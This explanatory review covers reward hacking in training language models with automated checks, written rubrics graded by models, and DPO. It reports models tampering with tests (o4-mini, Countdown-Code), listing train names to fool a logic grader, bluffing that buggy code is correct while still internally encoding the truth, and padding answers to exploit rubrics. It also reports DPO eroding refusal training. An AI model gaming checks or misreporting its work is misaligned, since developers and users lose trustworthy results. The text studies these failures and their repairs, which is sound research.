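A test suite checks a program on only a few inputs, so it will pass a program that stores the expected results, or an ordinary attempt with a bug that the tests miss. Giving HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, 80 times as many tests lowered measured pass rates by as much as 29%. Larger suites can also reject correct programs. Zhang counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests and failed the larger set, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

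**Answer matching.** In the arithmetic problem above, a response might give −671.119 for the first subtraction, which is ten too low, and then make a second error of ten in the other direction. The errors cancel, so the response ends at the correct answer, 79.637, and earns full reward. This is a false positive for a developer who wants valid reasoning, but it does no harm to one who wants only the number.

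A model can also get the right answer by remembering it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test set, when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. Training the Qwen model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. A rising score on problems that a model may have seen is weak evidence that it reasons better.

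Matching also misses correct answers in unexpected forms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) notes that checkers struggle with units, as in "3 hours", and that writing thorough rules takes time and expertise. Rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science.

**Proofs.** The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, shows how easily the two can differ. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

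That statement would do little damage as a training prompt, because it is false and no proof of it would earn a reward. The errors that can be gamed are those that make a statement too easy to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem whose hypotheses contradict one another, so that a trivial argument proves it. Other problems omit half of the original question. Lean's arithmetic conventions can also silently change a statement's meaning, since 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers and division by zero gives 0. Automatic checks of 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, raised 4,833 warnings. Lean could confirm 398 of them, for example by proving a counterexample. The versions overlap, so these counts are not an error rate.

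Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner estimate in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They wrote 50 statements by hand and reviewed each one in depth, but an audit by AI models then found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Automatic translation is riskier still. One pipeline that translated answers into Lean and then proved them had a precision of 84.5%, so about one accepted answer in six was wrong.

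Sometimes the formal statement is correct but narrower than a reader would assume. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the mathematics papers it posted in October 2026. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For a paper proving Lech's multiplicity conjecture, the main Lean theorem is one of the paper's corollaries.

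The software around the kernel can also fail. Until version 4.20.0, a bug allowed Lean to report success for proofs that the kernel had not properly checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on the bug.

### Faults in the check and faults in the starting model

A gap in a check does harm only if the model learns to exploit it during training. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this happened. Each task describes some trains, labels them eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual grader applies the rule to the same trains and compares the labels, so an answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name passes. To catch this, the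 researchers gave every train and car a new name, kept the colours and other attributes, and ran the same answer again. The renaming makes a list of names fail but doesn't affect a real rule.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model were trained on the same tasks for about 500 steps, with only the grader changed. With the usual grader, scores before and after renaming rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the renaming grader there was almost no gap, so the usual grader was at fault.

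The second result is weaker than it looks, because an answer that passes after renaming will nearly always pass before it. A long rule that described each eastbound train by its own combination of attributes would also pass after renaming, without capturing any general pattern. Detecting this would require testing the rule on unseen trains.

Released models also listed names. GPT-5 nano did so on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, and GPT-5 on one. GPT-5 mini never did at low reasoning effort, but did on more than 80 of 1,000 tasks at high effort. Helff and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call the behaviour specific to models trained with RLVR. They found none of it in other models, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR showed none either. A later Olmo model with more reinforcement learning listed names 13 times, which fits their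 view that longer training brings out the behaviour.

The starting model also affects how much harm a faulty check does. When Egashira and colleagues built a grader that accepted any response containing a chosen word, the results ranged from a plateau to collapse. They explained the difference by the word's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under correct grading, of the starting policy's responses that contain the word. In a group of eight with two correct responses (advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, as before), a word that appears in one correct and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of 0.58, and a word that appears only in wrong responses has −0.58.

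The word "Certainly", which tended to open responses with sound arithmetic, only stalled progress. The word "python", which brought in code that the model couldn't run, caused the collapse. Tests with many three-token phrases showed the same pattern, with common phrases that had a negative conditional advantage leading to collapse and rare ones fading away. The researchers had deliberately put the fault in the check, but its effect was determined by what the starting model already tended to write.

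*Countdown-Code* shows how such habits can get into a model by accident. Khalifa and colleagues collected worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes tampered with the tests, unprompted, when it could not solve a puzzle. They then used a standard filter that kept every example that passed the tests, including those that passed because of tampering. Some of the models fine-tuned on the filtered examples then began tampering during reinforcement learning.

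In a further experiment, they fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed tampering. Three small models began tampering sooner at 10% or 20% than at 5%. The examples also seem to have taught a particular method. A model that had seen them overrode the test, while one that discovered tampering on its own changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

When the researchers removed the tampering examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning on the most susceptible model, tampering stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, so the examples had caused the tampering in that model. The check was also flawed because it let the policy edit its own tests, and two models exploited this without having seen any tampering examples. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also found rapid exploitation in this environment when 10% of the demonstrations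 were contaminated.

### Paying for a claim that the check cannot confirm

Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when training under this asymmetry leads a model to bluff. In their setup, the model reads a program and answers either CORRECT, which earns a reward b without any check, or BUGGY with a counterexample, which earns r if the program fails on that input. On a buggy program, answering CORRECT is a bluff that always earns b, while offering a counterexample earns r only with probability p, the model's success rate at finding valid ones.

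Suppose that k of n responses to a buggy program bluff and the rest attempt a counterexample. The average reward is (k·b + (n − k)·p·r)/n. Subtracting this from b gives the expected advantage of a bluff:

(n − k)/n · (b − p·r)

Whenever a group contains both kinds of answer, training favours bluffing if b > p·r and counterexamples if p·r > b, whatever the value of k. One of the coding models started with p = 0.735, so if the reward for a bluff is 1, the reward for a valid counterexample has to be more than 1.36 for training to favour counterexamples.

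The same comparison applies to rewards for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, then answering is worthwhile only when λ is below p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering correctly. For a model that answers 70% of problems correctly, that limit is about 2.3. A larger penalty teaches the model to say "I don't know" even when it knows the answer.

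Bottman and Oblomkov tested ratios on both sides of 1 in seven settings, which covered code, grade-school mathematics and a logic task with the same structure. They count a run as collapsed if the model gives the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where bluffing is possible. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but most runs with ratios well below 1 did. In the logic task, a probe fitted to the model's internal activations before training still separated true cases from false ones afterwards, so the models still encoded the distinction even though they had stopped reporting it.

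A working check can help a run recover its honesty when the ratio is just below 1. At a ratio of 0.95 in the logic task, all four runs first became less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because training raised p from 0.77 to about 0.86. In four control runs, honest answers were rewarded at random, with the same average reward. Practice brought no gain in these runs, and all four collapsed.

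Rewarding counterexamples too heavily also does damage. At a ratio of 2, two coding models still recognised 78% and 79% of correct programs, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 52% and 45%, because the push towards BUGGY spread from buggy programs to correct ones. When the ratio is only slightly above 1, correct programs initially push the model towards answering CORRECT for every program. At 1.25, the models' honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training stopped.

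The flaw is in the reward, which gives credit for an unverified verdict. The starting model's success rate determines how much this matters. The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and each coding result comes from a single run. The threshold of 1 also assumes that training does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, but standard GRPO does, which moves the threshold.

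### Repairs and what they cost

The easiest fix is to limit the policy's access to its grader. Developers can make test files read-only, which prevents tampering, and keep some tests hidden, which makes it harder to write code that fits only the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite one such effort that cut exploits by AI agents from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success, and another that repaired 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60. Code with a bug that the hidden tests miss is still rewarded. More tests help only if they are correct, and in one audit 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected a known good solution.

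If the policy must have write access, a program can compare the files before and after the policy runs and lower the reward if it tampered with them. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, this suppressed tampering while performance on the puzzle kept improving. Forbidding tampering in the prompt also suppressed it, but with the strict version of the instruction, the share of puzzles solved fell to zero. Filtering the fine-tuning data worked best, and it requires a correct grader only once, before training begins.

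Varied inputs, such as Helff and colleagues' renamed trains, require an extra run of the check for each response. The developer also has to know which changes should leave a good answer valid, which is easy to tell for names in a logic puzzle but harder for a bug report.

Training can use a more expensive grader on some steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect grader at every tenth step was enough to get past a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the rewarded word alongside correct work.

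The most thorough repair is to reward only claims that come with a certificate. In the logic task, where both verdicts can be certified, Bottman and Oblomkov found that models trained this way stayed at least 90% honest. For the claim that a program is correct, the certificate is a formal proof. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI system that translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem covers every compression level, but only files smaller than one gibibyte. It also doesn't show that compression makes files smaller, since a compressor and decompressor that left every file unchanged would satisfy it too.

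Producing formal proofs has become much faster. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that formalising a 166-page OpenAI paper by hand would have taken about 132,800 hours of work, whereas OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours. Checking the result can still require a powerful computer. The Xena post describes running out of memory while compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeding only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Making sure that the statements are the right ones is still slow, and Browning and colleagues needed ten months to do it for their 50 statements.

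## Using written criteria graded by a language model

A question about the side effects of a medicine has many acceptable answers, and no program can tell them from the bad ones. For tasks like this, developers often use a rubric, a weighted list of written criteria for one prompt. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the response's training score is the share of the total weight it earns.

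### How a rubric becomes a score

Suppose a prompt x has several criteria. Let wⱼ be the weight of criterion j, and let cⱼ(x, y) be 1 if the grader marks response y as meeting it and 0 otherwise. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the score as

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

An answer check is the special case with one criterion, marked by a program.

Some rubrics also list faults, which carry negative weights. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, deducts points for each fault in a response and divides the result by the total positive weight. PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial tasks, has a version that instead gives points for each fault a response avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute weights. Both methods give the same training signal under GRPO, because on any one prompt one score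 is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other, and GRPO's advantage calculation cancels both changes.

Criteria written by experts are expensive, so language models write most of the rubrics used in training. Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI models a reference answer for each prompt and had them write 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential (weighted 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, used a longer procedure to write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. Several models propose criteria for the same prompt, the proposals are merged, and a model then compares two excellent responses to find harder criteria that distinguish them. Medical and writing prompts averaged more than 30 criteria each.

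### From general principles to criteria for one prompt

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 that guided training with the same list of principles for every prompt. In two papers from July 2025, each prompt had its own criteria instead.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test, in relative terms, compared with having the grader mark each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt. In the best variant, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, instead of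 using the formula above. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench evaluation, so part of that gain may come from responses that suit this particular grader. This problem is less likely to affect the multiple-choice result.

The other paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), compared the two approaches. Given responses of varying quality to each instruction, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model lists the ways a response could fail, turns them into yes/no questions and rates each question's importance from 0 to 100. The same model then grades two new responses on every question, averaging 25 scores to reduce noise. If a question is about something countable, such as the number of commas, a program also checks it. The higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a training pair.

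The researchers used the same recipe with two leading reward models choosing the preferred response, and with the 72-billion-parameter grader choosing without a checklist. These are the scores on two tests of instruction following:

| Source of the preference | IFEval (average) | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
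| Same grader, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The improvement came from the checklist, since training with the same grader but no checklist made the policy worse. The title still overstates the result, because the policy trained with the Skywork reward model beat the checklist policy by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. The researchers also trained on fixed pairs of responses, which gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the grader's mistakes than reinforcement learning does. Even so, early versions of the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material.

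Rubrics can also cover things that checking only the answer would miss. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes criteria that penalise false steps in a mathematical argument.

### How a padded answer can win

Suppose a rubric has three criteria of the form "mentions X", each with a weight of 3, and an accuracy criterion with a weight of 1. A short, correct answer that mentions one of the three items scores (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4. A padded answer that mentions all three but contains an error scores 9/10 = 0.9.

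The grader applied the criteria correctly. If a GRPO group of eight contains four answers of each kind, every padded answer gets an advantage of +1 and every short one gets −1, so training makes the padded answers more likely. The accuracy criterion would need a weight above 6, more than twice the weight of any single mention, to reverse the ranking.

A rubric score can be wrong because the grader gives credit for a criterion that the response does not meet, or because the rubric omits or underweights something important, even if the grader applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to measure these two problems separately.

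### Measuring grader error during training

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on rubrics from *RubricHub*, with separate runs for about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each domain had one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. For reference, a panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses against the same rubrics. The panel was not used in training. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both domains.

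The main statistic is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the researchers find the criteria that the training grader credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. Then

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the new credits are worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects credits worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. Requiring all three panel members to reject a credit keeps the estimate low.

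With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher panel scores in medicine, but their exploitation rates rose by about the same amount. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

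The rate can rise even if the policy is not finding new ways to fool the grader. Once the policy has learned most of what it can, genuine new credits become rare, so mistaken ones make up more of the total. HealthBench scores, a separate check, also diverged. Under the weak grader, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong grader, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

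In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the response supplied only some of several required parts. In another 35%, the grader credited something that the response implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Both graders already had instructions in their prompt to give credit only when a response met every part of a criterion, so clearer instructions alone may not help much.

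The remaining exploitation under the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is harder to interpret because some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts on a separate set of responses, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' marks about as well as the panel members did.

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the study also proposes a measure that needs no outside grader, called the self-internalization gap. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute how likely the same policy finds each response with and without the rubric:

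gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative. A gap of −0.2 means that a typical token is about 18% less likely without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, what the policy writes without the rubric becomes more like what it would write with it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the weak-grader runs, the training score gave no signal to stop, but the gap peaked mid-run. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping at this peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best.

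This measure works because the policy was already good at following a rubric it could see. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the criteria were in its prompt, whereas the weak-grader run never got above 0.38 without them. For the same reason, the measure only shows how far a policy has absorbed its rubric and cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. In the strong-grader runs, the gap kept narrowing to the end even though other evidence pointed to falling quality.

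### When the rubric is the problem

That evidence comes from comparing responses before and after training in the medical run with the strong grader. When the three panel models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without it, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. (Counts in the paper's appendix, which exclude ties, give 86.3% and 82.2%.) Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, were:

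| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, much like the mentions in the invented rubric above, which carry nine-tenths. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

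The imbalance arises partly because a rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer contains, but cannot list every way an answer might mislead. It is also easier for the grader to check whether a statement is present than to judge whether it is true.

However, judging without the rubric could penalize longer answers. The models were prompted to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness counted false claims, so a longer answer could score lower even if the proportion of its claims that were false was no higher. As responses to a given prompt met more presence criteria, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false barely changed. A reader who values coverage might mind the extra false claims less than the ratings suggest.

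A stronger grader reduced the decline in answer quality but did not eliminate it. As scored by GPT-5.4, one of the panel models, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. They also did not test whether changing the weights would prevent the decline, so the link between the 90.2% figure and the worse answers is a correlation.

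### How good the grader has to be

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion about graders. The team screened 52 models, chose 12 as training graders, and trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench and PRBench. Three frontier models scored the results.

Graders that agreed more with those frontier models did not always train better policies. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and mistaken credits) of 0.81 compared with 0.71. But on the mixed HealthBench set, the 8-billion-parameter policy improved from 0.33 before training to only 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, compared with 0.46 with Grok 4.20.

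Gemma 4 26B had the best average result among the cheap graders. Across 18 comparisons, policies trained with it scored on average 0.010 below those trained with the best grader in each comparison. It achieved 95% of the available improvement and cost about 99% less to run than the reference models. Plesner and colleagues picked it after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance should expect a larger gap. When the cheapest grader with at least 80% agreement was used instead, the average gap was 0.027, and policies achieved only 46% of the available improvement on the mixed HealthBench set.

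Some graders made the policies much worse. Training with LFM2 24B, which had the lowest agreement of the twelve graders, shrank the smallest policy's average response from 808 tokens to about one. Agreement did not predict every failure. Qwen3 8B had an F1 score of about 0.76, similar to Gemma 4 26B's, but policies of all three sizes trained with it finished well below their starting scores. On the hard HealthBench tasks, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Plesner and colleagues could not explain these declines.

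The two studies are compatible, partly because a cheap grader isn't necessarily a weak one. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, was also one of Plesner and colleagues' 12 graders, and in their screening it cost about 5% as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6. Another reason is training length. Plesner and colleagues evaluated their HealthBench policies at step 99 and their PRBench policies at step 49. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the HealthBench scores under the weak and strong graders differed by only 0.012 at step 100, but by 0.039 by step 450. Steps in the two studies are only roughly comparable, but anyone who stopped the longer runs at step 100 would also have judged the weak grader good enough.

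The evaluations differed too. Plesner and colleagues scored their policies against rubrics throughout, which can reveal grading errors but not flaws in the rubrics themselves. They did not run a dedicated test for reward hacking. Their policies' responses also grew longer. On PRBench, the average length rose from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit, and in some runs the limit cut off nearly every response.

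### Which grader biases a policy learns to exploit

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which biases a grader has. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed in which the researchers add the bias themselves. One grader gives a score without the added bias, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if a chosen feature is present. The four features were particular words, a certain tone, self-praise and a specific format.

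The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each bias on two datasets. In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy never learned to produce the feature, perhaps because responses with it were too rare at the start.

The biases took very different amounts of time to emerge. Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking in the six runs to between step 68 and step 478. They compared these starting points with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses. On the instruction-following dataset, hacking began earlier for features with higher ratios. It began at step 116 for particular words (ratio 1.09), step 301 for format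 (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). The medical dataset showed the same ordering.

This resembles the result of Egashira and colleagues in arithmetic, where the effect of a rewarded word depended on how good the responses containing it already were. A feature that accompanies good answers spreads with them at first, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Six runs are too few for a general rule, but the ratio is easy to compute from early samples. A later start to the gaming did not mean less damage. Training on medical prompts raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 with the clean grader alone, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus.

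### Repairing the grader's target

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step and scores all responses to a prompt on the remaining criteria. This is meant to make a shortcut tied to one criterion earn a reward only some of the time.

On average, dropout leaves a response's lead over its group unchanged apart from scale. What changes is the noise. If criterion k contributes aₖ to the lead and each criterion drops out independently with probability f, then

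average lead = (1 − f) Σ aₖ
variance of the lead = f(1 − f) Σ aₖ²

Suppose one response gains 4 points from a single criterion and another gains 1 point from each of four. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. Noisier rewards may make models slower to learn shortcuts that rely on one criterion, although the researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

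They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference measure, on benchmarks outside the training data. The table shows the reference score for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

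Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. Late in training, the dropout runs still scored below the peak of ordinary training, so a developer who can detect that peak would do better to stop there. The largest gains across model sizes were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, and in one setting the smallest model gained nothing. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Another method, which gave more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's responses, also did worse than using the unmodified rubric.

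Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to one in two, and it improved the reference score further at every model size.

Dropout does not add a penalty that the criteria lack. In the example with three mentions and one accuracy criterion, the padded answer still scores higher whichever criterion is removed.

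**Adding a holistic score.** In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) average the rubric score with an overall mark from a language model and, where possible, the pass rate on checks written as code. The overall mark can offset a gap in the rubric if it is sensitive enough. With equal weights and no code checks, the short answer in the example scores higher than the padded one only if its overall mark is more than 0.5 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the combined reward improved all four policies, by 4.7 to 8.7 points averaged over five benchmarks. However, the researchers reduced the weight of the overall mark as training went on, and in the medical and science runs described above, gaming did the most harm later in training.

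*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a rubric before training by having one language model write a bad response that meets every criterion. In one example, the response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the name. If an independent grader confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now scores lower and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still in place. This process runs for at most seven rounds.

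The resulting rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out actual bad responses. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain came from better criteria. The researchers then trained three policies with each method's rubrics, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The lead held on measures that correct for length and formatting, which the researchers call indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Unlike the dropout study, this one did not track a reference score through training, so it is unclear whether the repaired rubrics would hold up in a longer run.

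**Updating rubrics during training.** A rubric written in advance can miss faults that appear only after the policy has changed. Some methods compare responses during training and write new criteria from the differences. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step, along with reweighting criteria and penalizing specific faults, but they did not test any of these changes. Updating also makes the training curve harder to interpret, because a score of 0.6 at step 400 may reflect different criteria from a score of 0.6 at step 100. To tell whether the policy has improved, developers need to score every checkpoint on the same fixed measure.

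## Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Most of the methods described so far use a grader throughout training, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses none. Developers collect the same human comparisons as for RLHF and fit the policy to them directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the objective that RLHF already used.

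### From the KL optimum to a loss

The derivation starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is impractical. The first step is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), so it cancels. If a is the chosen response and b the rejected one, the difference, or margin, is

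m = β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x))

The last step is to put this margin into the loss that developers use for reward models:

loss = − average over comparisons of log σ(m)

Minimising this loss is ordinary supervised learning. For each comparison, the training code computes the probability of both responses under the policy and under a frozen copy of the starting model. Each update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight of β · σ(−m), so a pair counts for less as its margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

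### What DPO removes and what it keeps

The implicit reward is β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). A response that has become twice as likely as it was before training has an implicit reward of 0.69β, and one that has become half as likely has −0.69β. DPO therefore removes the separate reward model but still fits a reward to people's choices. If labellers favour long answers or answers that agree with the user, the implicit reward will tend to favour them too. Lamparth and colleagues treat the implicit reward as a proxy like any other, and use this to extend their analysis of bias correction to DPO.

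The main argument for DPO is that it is simple, since it needs no reward model, no sampling during training and little tuning. In the original experiments, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, but developers also choose DPO for larger projects when online training is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) used about 21,000 preference pairs to train an agent that carries out research tasks, without running the agent during training.

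DPO also has a safety advantage. Developers can inspect every comparison before training begins, and the policy never receives a score for a response it has just generated, so it can't learn by trial and error that the grader overrates some phrase. It can still learn a bad habit that the comparisons favour, and it can drift towards responses that the comparisons don't cover.

### How the loss can improve while good answers become rarer

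The loss depends on the chosen response's gain relative to the rejected one. It does not require the chosen response to become more likely. Suppose each response starts with a probability of 0.10. Here are two policies that training might produce:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Policy A | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.945 |
| Policy B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

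Under policy A, the chosen response is half as likely as before, and the rejected one is a twentieth as likely. The margin has grown by β(log 0.5 − log 0.05), or 2.3β. With β = 1, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.10, but 0.145 of probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. Policy B has the same margin and loss, although it produces the chosen response ten times as often as policy A does.

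Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for the fall in the chosen response's probability. They produced it by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. They attribute this to each update moving the model along the difference between its internal vectors for the two words. Similar words share much of their vectors, so subtraction cancels the shared part, and the remainder can point towards words with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

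The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than a common fix, adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen responses.

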